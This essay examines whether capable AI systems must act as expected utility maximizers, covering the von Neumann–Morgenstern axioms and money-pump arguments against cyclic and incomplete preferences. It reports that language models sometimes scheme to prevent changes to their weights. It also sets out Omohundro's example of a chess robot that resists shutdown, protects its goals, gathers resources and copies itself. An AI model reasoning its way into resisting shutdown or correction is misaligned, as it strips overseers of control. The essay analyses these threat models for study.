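# Must a Rational Advanced Agent Be Representable as a Utility Maximizer?

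## Preferences, lotteries and the argument for utility maximization

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) that follows it assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. Economists have used the theory since the 1940s to model rational decision-makers. Since 2007, some writers on AI safety have also used it to predict that a capable AI system will end up behaving like an expected utility maximizer, whatever its initial design. They argue that any other way of choosing would leave the system open to sure losses.

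If the forecast holds, people can know something about advanced systems before anyone builds them. Steve Omohundro, the AI researcher who brought the argument into discussions of AI, applied it to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms alike. He concluded that even a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Such resistance is now less hypothetical, because language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a forum post, considers two explanations. Almost any mind may converge on such behaviour once it is smart enough, or the models may be imitating what people have predicted and feared about AI. The argument for utility maximization, if it is sound, favours the first explanation.

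### Preferences and lotteries

An agent prefers A to B, as the term is used here, if it is disposed to choose A when both are available. This definition covers software as well as people because it does not refer to feelings or reasons. An agent is indifferent between A and B if it would take either, but even the smallest improvement to one would make it prefer that one. It has a preferential gap if it prefers neither, and a small improvement to one may not change that. For example, someone torn between two careers will often still be torn if one of them pays an extra €100 a year.

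Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory takes its options to be lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B. A sure outcome is the special case with probability 1. If a lottery L gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, the expected utility of L is

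EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Maximizing expected utility is different from maximizing expected money. A person whose whole savings are $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. She is still maximizing expected utility if losing her savings would lower her utility by more than a quarter of what winning would add.

An agent is representable as a utility maximizer if there is one assignment of numbers to outcomes such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. This definition concerns only the agent's preferences, whatever process produces them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this in his 2017 Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible.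 If Robert succeeds, then (leaving aside options too large for his budget) he will spend as though he had put a price on a life. For example, he might accept every option that saves a life for less than $500,000 and refuse every option that costs more. The price correctly describes his spending even though he may find the idea repugnant and never think of a number, and just moves money around until he cannot see how to save anyone else.

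AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximizing expected utility as a procedure of assigning values and probabilities to outcomes, then choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. A system can be representable as a utility maximizer without running this procedure, and the mathematics establishes only representability.

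### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. These conditions are now usually stated as four axioms about preferences over lotteries. Below, pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Offered jobs in Oslo and Lisbon, it either prefers one or regards them as so exactly matched that a slightly higher salary would decide it. Preferential gaps violate this axiom.
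2. Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as water likes tea at least as much as water. The plainest failure is a cycle of strict preferences: A over B, B over C, C over A.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, then for any C and any probability p above 0 and below 1 it prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. Someone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Paris also prefers a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of Rome to one with a 10% chance of Paris, if the losing tickets pay the same.
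4. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A is better than B, and some gamble with a low enough chance of A is worse than B. Someone who prefers two euros to one, and one euro to death, would accept some minute risk of death for the second euro.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of an experiment known as the Allais paradox, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is just the first one placed behind a coin flip that pays nothing on heads. Anyone with both preferences has no utility function over these sums. The first preference requires

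u($1m) > 0.9u($5m) + 0.1u($0),

and halving both sides and adding 0.5u($0) gives

0.5u($1m) + 0.5u($0) > 0.45u($5m) + 0.55u($0),

which is the reverse of the second preference.

### The theorem

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent is representable as a utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each doesn't change any preferences over lotteries.

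One direction of the proof constructs the utilities. Suppose an agent has three possible outcomes: a week in Rome (the best), a weekend at a lake, and staying home (the worst). Completeness and transitivity ensure that such a ranking exists. We assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The agent then chooses between the lake for certain and a gamble that gives Rome with probability p and home otherwise. It takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and the lake when p is close to 0. Given continuity, it is indifferent at some value of p in between. If that value is 0.6, the utility of the lake is 0.6.

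The same number can be used in every other choice because of independence. Consider a lottery with a 40% chance of Rome, a 50% chance of the lake and a 10% chance of home. Since the agent is indifferent between the lake and a 60% chance of Rome, independence implies that replacing the lake with that gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a gamble between Rome and home in which the chance of Rome is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which is also the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a 70% chance of Rome to a 60% chance, so it prefers the lottery to a certain weekend at the lake. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent always prefers the higher chance.

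So the 0.6 records the agent's choices in a form that can legitimately be averaged. It need not measure pleasure, and it does not show that the agent desires "utility" in addition to the things it wants. The theorem also takes probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the approach to cases such as horse races, where different people assign different probabilities.

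The theorem shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a utility function of the required kind. An agent that violates independence has no such function, but the theorem does not imply that it will lose anything as a result. The axioms involve no trades, opponents or sequences of decisions.

### From axioms to sure losses

The founders of the theory started from a list of conditions that they thought a rational agent must accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) pointed out that it is hard to argue that an AI system which "evolved in some complicated way" will obey any such list. He thought it much stronger to show that disobeying wastes resources, so he recast the axioms in terms of vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. He counted space, time, matter and free energy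 as the resources, since any computation or action uses them. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences among three cities would waste time and fuel driving in circles. For choices under uncertainty, he pointed to sets of bets that an agent would accept and that would lose it money whatever the outcome. He concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

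A month later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) wrongly presented the link to resource loss as the basic content of the expected utility theorem. That link needs a separate argument for each axiom.

Omohundro also had to explain why AI systems would remove their vulnerabilities when animals and people have kept so many. He argued that evolution corrects only mistakes that do harm in the current environment. He had once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Natural selection would remove that habit only if shiny bumpers were common. But an AI system that could inspect and rewrite its own code could look for weaknesses before anyone exploited them. In a March 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that the system would have an incentive to do so if the repair did not take too many resources.

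Yudkowsky's version uses the idea of a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than another strategy the agent could have followed. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had not traded. No consistent value of an orange explains her trades, because she gives four apples per orange in the first and accepts two apples for an orange in the second. Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases to a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must look consistent in some corresponding way. He holds that expected utility is the only structure with this kind of support. He grants that his own demonstrations are not proofs, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's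 complete class theorem for the real argument about choices under uncertainty. Critics have since denied that any theorem establishes what the argument needs.

He is more guarded about AI systems themselves. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* predicts how advanced agents will look to human observers. If an inconsistency loses the system a lot and is simple enough for people to foresee, it should also be easy enough for the system, its programmers or its training to remove. People should therefore expect to be unable to predict a specific large inconsistency in an advanced agent's behaviour.

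### The argument in steps

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves the agent with something it likes less than what it could have kept. An agent is exploitable if it is vulnerable to a money pump. The coherence argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that is not representable as a utility maximizer is exploitable.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be exploitable.
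3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will be representable as utility maximizers.

In the philosophical literature, the first premise is called exploitability and the second avoidance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem partly supports exploitability by showing that an agent with no utility function must violate at least one of the four axioms. The premise also requires four money pumps, one against violations of each axiom. With only three, an agent could safely violate the remaining axiom and so be unexploitable without being a utility maximizer. Avoidance is a prediction about engineering and competition. It is usually defended on the grounds that developers will put great effort into making systems competent, and that a system which can be persuaded to give up its resources is to that extent incompetent.

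Forecasting behaviour requires a further premise, informativeness: knowing that a system will act as if it maximized expected utility helps to predict what it will do. Step 3 can be true even if this premise is false, because with enough freedom in choosing the utility function, one can fit it to any behaviour. Arguments about AI risk usually need the system to be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

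### Stable goals, resources and the off switch

Omohundro derived behaviour directly from a utility function, using the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off, and that resisting would take the time of 10 games and work half the time. Resisting then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 990 = 495 further wins, and complying has 0. The robot therefore prefers to resist, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself and it need not fear death.

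The case for stable goals is similar. The robot uses its current utility function to evaluate any proposed change to that function. A successor that cared about checkers would win fewer games of chess, so the change scores badly and the robot acts to prevent it. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. If storing the utility function took up a lot of memory, an agent might delete parts it never expected to use, and an agent in a conflict might give itself a preference for retaliation to deter an enemy.

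Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which would play better with more computing power and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The protective measures it describes also include making copies of the system and scattering them, so that losing any one matters less.

*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) listed four such tendencies: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (*The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro, 2007). Designers could in principle counteract them by writing a different utility function, for example one that limits the use of resources. A robot whose utility function ranked compliance with the off switch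 above any number of chess games would make the same kind of calculation and let itself be turned off.

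## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

The coherence argument needs a money pump against violations of each of the four axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) tries to supply them. He defends completeness, transitivity and independence with pumps that he finds compelling, and continuity with an argument that he calls almost a money pump. He starts with cyclic preferences, which philosophers have discussed most.

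An agent can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers the sweeter cup. So if A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

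Weighing several criteria can also produce cyclic preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz's 2000 paper *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a hundred options ranked on a hundred criteria. Each option beats the next on ninety-nine of the criteria, and the last beats the first on ninety-nine.

### The classic pump

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds A. An exploiter offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit of money. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays. The exploiter then offers B in exchange for C and another unit, and finally A in exchange for B and a third. The agent now holds A again and is 3 units poorer.

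An agent with cyclic preferences always prefers some other option to the one it holds, so a money pump needs a stricter definition here. In this debate, an agent is exploited only if it ends up with something it could have kept for free, minus a payment. An agent that starts with A and finishes with B has not been exploited in this sense, even though it prefers A to B.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In it, an academic chooses between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post when the difference in pay is small and the better-paid one when it is large, so his preferences form a cycle. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three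 changes he has his original offer and $60 less. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was about exploitation. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may have meant only that the academic would regret whichever post he chose.

The classic pump makes four assumptions:

- The agent decides each offer alone, as if no other offer would follow.
- The payments leave the cycle intact. Writing C − 1 for "has C and has paid 1 unit", the agent must prefer C − 1 to A, B − 2 to C − 1, and A − 3 to B − 2. Gustafsson assumes only that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, so that some charge is small enough. If the agent cares only about things that come in whole units, the exploiter can charge a small chance of losing one.
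- The preferences stay the same throughout. An agent that stopped preferring C to A would be safe, but only because it had given up the cycle.
- The description of an outcome leaves out its history. A − 3 counts as the same outcome whether the agent paid a single fee of 3 units or made three pointless swaps.

An agent that decides on each offer in isolation is choosing myopically. The two main alternatives are sophisticated and resolute choice. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and treats those predictions as facts when deciding what to do now. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it, even at points where it would otherwise prefer to deviate.

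### How foresight stops the classic pump

Losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. Both Rabinowicz and Gustafsson therefore require that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. An agent with that knowledge faces this decision tree:

```
Offer 1: swap A for C, pay 1
├─ refuse: A
└─ accept: go to offer 2
   Offer 2: swap C for B, pay 1
   ├─ refuse: C − 1
   └─ accept: go to offer 3
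      Offer 3: swap B for A, pay 1
      ├─ refuse: B − 2
      └─ accept: A − 3
```

A sophisticated agent solves the tree by backward induction, starting with the last choice and working back. At offer 3 it would accept, because it prefers A − 3 to B − 2. Accepting offer 2 would therefore lead to A − 3, while refusing would leave it with C − 1. It prefers C − 1, so it would refuse. Accepting offer 1 therefore leads to C − 1, while refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C − 1, so it accepts, pays 1 unit and makes no further swaps.

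Rabinowicz shows that foresight protects a sophisticated agent from any series of swaps that ends as soon as the agent refuses one. Such an agent correctly foresees where its first swap will lead, so it makes that swap only if it prefers the result to what it already has. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that foresight defeats the pump, and Rabinowicz agreed in 1995. In 1997, however, Rabinowicz found a series that foresight does not stop.

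### An exploiter who repeats the offer

Rabinowicz's repaired pump runs for three rounds even if the agent refuses an offer, because the exploiter makes the same offer again in the next round. The result depends only on the number of swaps. None gives A, one gives C − 1, two give B − 2 and three give A − 3. The agent reasons backwards from the last round as follows.

| Round | Swaps already made | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Choice |
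|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A − 3 | B − 2 | accept |
| 3 | 1 | B − 2 | C − 1 | accept |
| 3 | 0 | C − 1 | A | accept |
| 2 | 1 | A − 3 | B − 2 | accept |
| 2 | 0 | B − 2 | C − 1 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | A − 3 | B − 2 | accept |

The agent accepts three times and ends with A − 3, although it could have kept A by refusing three times. It foresees this, but it also foresees that it will accept every later offer. Refusing now would therefore mean only one fewer swap in total, and the agent always prefers the result of one more swap. Rabinowicz extends the proof to cycles of any length and to any number of rounds, provided the payments never break the cycle.

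The argument is weakest in its assumption about how the agent expects to choose after a mistake. Suppose the agent believes that if it accepted the first offer, it would wrongly refuse the other two and end with C − 1. It also believes that if it refused the first offer, it would choose sensibly afterwards and end with B − 2. It prefers B − 2 to C − 1, so it refuses. These beliefs are consistent, because they predict bad choices only after a choice that was already bad. Ruling them out requires assuming that a rational agent trusts its future rationality even after evidence against it, which is hard to defend.

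Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tried to construct a pump that does not rely on the agent predicting its own choices. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers it a unit of A in exchange for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A plus a fee. The agent prefers to accept each offer whatever it does about the others, but if it accepts all three, it ends up with its original bundle minus the fee. The pump works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if how much the agent wants another unit does not depend on how many it already has.

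### Paying up front

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the problem of trust after mistakes by reversing the order of the offers. The only offer with a fee comes first, and accepting any offer ends the series.

```
Offer 1: pay 1 to keep A and hear no more offers
├─ accept: A − 1
└─ refuse: go to offer 2
   Offer 2: swap A for B, free of charge
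   ├─ accept: B
   └─ refuse: go to offer 3
      Offer 3: swap A for C, free of charge
      ├─ accept: C
      └─ refuse: A
```

At offer 3 the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At offer 2 the choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. At offer 1 the choice is therefore between A − 1 and B. It prefers A − 1, so it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free.

This argument requires the agent to expect to choose rationally later only as long as it has made no mistake. Suppose that refusing both offer 1 and offer 2 were rational. The agent would then still be rational at offer 3 and would take C. Refusing offer 2 would therefore mean giving up B for C, which it likes less, so that refusal would be irrational. Now suppose that refusing offer 1 were rational. The agent would then take B at offer 2, so it would have given up A − 1 for B, which it also likes less.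 Refusing offer 1 is therefore irrational too.

The loss can be large. Suppose that one extra cent never reverses any of the agent's preferences, however much it is already paying. The last offer is then C for 1 cent, the one before it B for 2 cents, the one before that A for 3 cents, and so on back to an opening offer to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the opening offer.

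Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had come close to this design. There, too, foresight leads a cyclic agent to defeat itself, but the agent only misses a bonus it could have had for certain, and nobody profits. Missing a bonus is weak evidence of irrationality, because agents with ordinary preferences sometimes cannot avoid it. An agent might face an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little money to A, but have to give all the money back and pay a penalty if it never stops. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. Critics have used such cases to argue that money pumps prove too much, since an agent that accepts every attractive offer ends up paying for A even though its preferences contain no cycle. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight cannot be rationally required to accept every offer. If it were, it would know at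 the first offer that accepting leads to a loss, and it would refuse.

### When the failure of transitivity is not a strict cycle

An agent can also violate transitivity by preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between C and A. Gustafsson turns such preferences into a strict cycle so that the upfront pump applies. One way is to subtract a fee from A that is small enough that the agent still prefers A minus the fee to B. Since the agent is indifferent between C and A, it should prefer C to A minus the fee, which completes the cycle.

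But the step from "indifferent to A" to "better than A minus a fee" already assumes some transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston might still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, which he argues against with a separate money pump.

His other method avoids that step by using gambles on three events, exactly one of which will happen.

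| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ never gives anything the agent likes less than what G₂ gives in the same event, and in at least one event G₁ gives something the agent likes more. The same is true of G₂ against G₃ and of G₃ against G₁. An agent that respects these comparisons therefore has strictly cyclic preferences among the gambles. Both methods assume completeness, but the pump against strict cycles does not.

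### What the upfront pump assumes

Two principles determine what the agent does in the upfront pump. The first, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The second is backward induction, restricted to points that the agent can reach without making a mistake.

Together with two more principles, the result implies that cyclic preferences are irrational. One is that a rational agent never knowingly pays for what it could have kept for free. The other is that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, however unlikely, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson says explicitly that he does not claim cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

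The coherence argument is a forecast, so it depends on the claim that agents with cyclic preferences would actually lose money. An agent that keeps its money is a counterexample to that claim, even if philosophers consider its method irrational.

### Resolute choice

McClennen's resolute agent has such a method. It plans to refuse all three upfront offers, does so, and keeps A. At offer 3 it turns down C, which it would have taken without a plan.

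To form a plan, the agent has to choose among all the possible results at once, and if its preferences are cyclic, each result is worse than some other. It can still choose by following a rule under which it rejects a result only if another is better than that result and better than everything that result beats. Given A, A − 1, B and C, the agent rejects only A − 1, because A is better than A − 1 and better than B, the only result A − 1 beats. The agent may then plan for A, B or C. Some cyclic agents may have no such rule and find no result worth choosing. Rabinowicz calls their cycles vicious, and resoluteness cannot help them because they have no plan to keep to.

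In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. He thinks an agent acts irrationally at the moment it follows its plan while preferring, all things considered, to deviate. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, as McClennen held, it escapes by giving up its cyclic preferences, as the money-pump argument is meant to show it should. If adopting the plan removes its ability to accept later offers, it has an option that the original decision tree lacks. The exploiter can respond by making that option expensive. For example, if committing to the plan cost the agent 2 units, paying the fee of 1 would again be the better choice.

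Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness, which he regards as a useful ability that people have in varying degrees, but not as a requirement of rationality. He also concludes that being exploitable does not prove an agent irrational. He compares an agent over time to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can charge her for swapping A for C, him for swapping C for B, and her again for swapping B for A. The couple ends up with A again and less money, though neither of them has cyclic preferences or makes a mistake.

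Chrisoula Andreou, who defends cyclic preferences, applies standards of rationality to whole series of choices. According to Johanna Thoma, Andreou's solution requires that an agent's choices together not leave her in a worse category of outcome than she could have reached. Thoma notes that this departs from the view, held by many decision theorists, that rationality constrains an agent only at a single moment.

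Gustafsson's first reply is that following an unwanted plan is irrational. This doesn't help forecast what AI systems will do, because the resolute agent still has A and its money. His point about preference change matters more. If a system avoids losses by changing its preferences whenever it makes a plan, an observer who sees it act on the plan will not see a cycle. But a system need not change its preferences to avoid losses. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that separability amounts to assuming an agent without memory. A program can easily store a plan, or a rule against paying for what it already holds, and check it before each trade.

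### Describing outcomes more finely

John Broome's best-known example seems to contain a cycle. A man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is the mountains. Staying at home after turning down Rome is then a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, so there are four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them don't form a cycle.

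A cyclic agent could use the same defence against the upfront pump. It prefers A − 1 to B, but it might prefer B to "A − 1 when I could have kept A", and so refuse to pay. With descriptions this fine, though, any series of choices is consistent with transitivity. For a similar reason, the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* resists the view that preferences should range over whole histories, since money-pump arguments would then make no sense.

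Broome therefore proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule and argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. Once the agent can no longer keep A, the fact that it once could is a sunk cost. The agent has not yet lost anything at the first upfront offer, but Gustafsson replies that it already knows it won't keep A, so it should treat A as gone. An agent that doubts backward induction has little reason to accept this reply. Gustafsson also acknowledges that limiting what an agent may care about goes beyond purely formal decision theory.

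Designers of an AI system need not respect that limit and could build one that cares about its record of trades and refuses to complete a money pump. Such a system could have transitive preferences over histories, and might even be representable as a utility maximizer over them, but an observer could predict almost nothing about its behavior from that fact alone.

### Self-regulation

In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a defence that requires neither a binding plan nor finer outcomes. As Gustafsson describes it, a self-regulating agent avoids, if it can, any step after which permissible choices might lead to an outcome it would reject from the full set of options. In the upfront pump, it would reject A − 1, so it refuses the first offer. It may then take B, but it has not paid for A.

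Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too, so refusing the first offer is still irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it is the relevant point for the coherence argument.

But Gustafsson also has a pump that works against the self-regulating agent. The agent holds a ticket that gives A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter first offers to leave the agent alone for 1 unit. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers a swap for 2 units: C if the ticket gave A, A if it gave B, or B if it gave C. Suppose payments of this size leave the preference cycle intact. The agent would then accept any of these swaps, so refusing the first offer amounts to holding the same ticket minus 2 units. Paying 1 unit is better. The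 agent would prefer to keep the ticket for free, but it expects to trade whatever the draw gives, so self-regulation cannot forbid either of the options it really has. It therefore pays 1 unit to avoid a swap that it would later choose to make.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism. They proved that behaviour can meet both conditions while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive an ordering of the options, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. A preference cycle therefore guarantees a loss only if one also assumes something about how the agent chooses over time.

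### Which agents lose money

The table shows how an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A fares in each pump. The results hold if the payments never break the cycle, the agent trusts its own rationality even after a mistake, and the agent can use the rule described above to choose from the full menu.

| How the agent chooses | Classic pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump | Ticket pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
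| Myopic | pays 3 | pays 3 | escapes | pays 2 |
| Sophisticated | escapes | pays 3 | pays 1 | pays 1 |
| Self-regulating | escapes | escapes | escapes | pays 1 |
| Resolute | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes |

The myopic agent escapes the upfront pump because it considers only the current offer. It won't pay to keep what it already has, it won't swap A for B, and at the end it takes C for free. An exploiter who doesn't know how the agent chooses may therefore pick a series of offers that earns nothing.

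Foresight alone does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences if it makes each choice according to its preferences among the options still available. A resolute agent with the same preferences loses nothing in any of these pumps, as long as it has a plan it is willing to adopt and can stick to it without giving up much.

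## Exploitation arguments for completeness, independence and continuity

An agent without cyclic preferences may still lack a utility function if it violates completeness, independence or continuity. Completeness matters most of the three, because the arguments for the other axioms rely on it.

### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent that has to choose between two options will pick one, but this doesn't show that its preferences are complete. If it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, it may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*. He tests which it is by making one option slightly better ("sweetening" it) or slightly worse ("souring" it).

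An agent that is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an extra bill. But suppose the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still has none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. The agent then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. In both cases it might make the original choice by tossing a coin, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell a gap from indifference.

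Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps in 1997. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent starts with A. It prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of A and A−.

```
Offer 1: swap A for B
├─ refuse: A
└─ accept: go to offer 2
   Offer 2: swap B for A−
   ├─ refuse: B
   └─ accept: A−
```

At offer 1, the agent does not prefer A to B, so it may swap A for B. At offer 2, it does not prefer B to A−, so it may swap B for A−. It then has A−, although it could have kept A. An agent indifferent between A and B would refuse the second offer, because it would prefer B to A−.

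Thornley calls this pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences allow the loss but do not require it. An agent that tossed a coin at each offer would lose the dollar a quarter of the time. A sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, has to pay in the upfront pump.

### A policy that prevents the loss

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gives up A for B at offer 1 therefore keeps B at offer 2 rather than switching to A−. Since it does not prefer A− to B, keeping B does not require it to pass up anything it prefers.

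He proves that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, while C was worse than B. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too, so turning down A could lead only to something worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A. The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers.

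The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows all the offers in advance, and that it can use backward induction. Transitivity is essential. If an agent with cyclic preferences applied the policy to the upfront pump, it would keep A for free, but like a resolute agent, it would have to turn down C, which it prefers to A. An agent with preferential gaps and transitive preferences never has to turn down an option it prefers to the one it ends up with.

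A commenter on the post found a flaw in the policy as Thornley first worded it. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favor of a lottery ticket it prefers, the ticket loses, and someone then offers the agent $39. The policy would forbid the agent from taking the $39. Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if the agent has not resolved any uncertainty since turning down the earlier option.

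Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the agent's preferences force it to take a loss. The pump relies on a rule that he derives from Chang's example. He argues that swapping B for A− cannot be irrational, since the agent does not prefer B and its earlier options no longer matter (the principle of decision-tree separability). But making both swaps is irrational, and an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap, A for B, must be irrational. A rational agent therefore keeps A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B.

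Another commenter objected that this rule treats a preferential gap like indifference. Suppose someone has no preference between apples and bananas. She can take a banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. The rule requires her to take the banana now, although she could just as well wait and take the apple. Thornley adds that a forecast about AI systems needs a different premise from Gustafsson's, namely that capable systems will in fact choose without regard to what they turned down earlier. A system that follows Thornley's policy does take those earlier options into account.

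### Choosing between whole plans

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something the agent strictly prefers to what it holds. This protects the agent from Chang's pump. But if someone offers it B for A, and then A+ (the egg plus a dollar) for B, the agent refuses the first trade and ends up with A when it could have had A+. Taken literally, Thornley's policy does not prevent this either, because the agent has not yet turned anything down when it gets the first offer.

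*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule that does. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), under which an agent discards every option it likes less than some other option, then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's agent applies this rule to whole plans. If several plans remain, it avoids any that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. In the example, keeping A is worse than ending up with A+, so the agent discards the plan of keeping A and may choose either B or A+.

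Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. The result holds for sophisticated agents under uncertainty. It also holds for agents that make a new plan at each step, provided the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do afterwards.

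### Will the gaps last?

An agent that avoids losses in these ways might still end up acting as if it had complete preferences, because each choice restricts later ones. After turning down the album for the egg, an agent that follows Thornley's policy can no longer swap the egg for the album minus a dollar, though it can still swap the egg for the album itself. Thornley concedes that after enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

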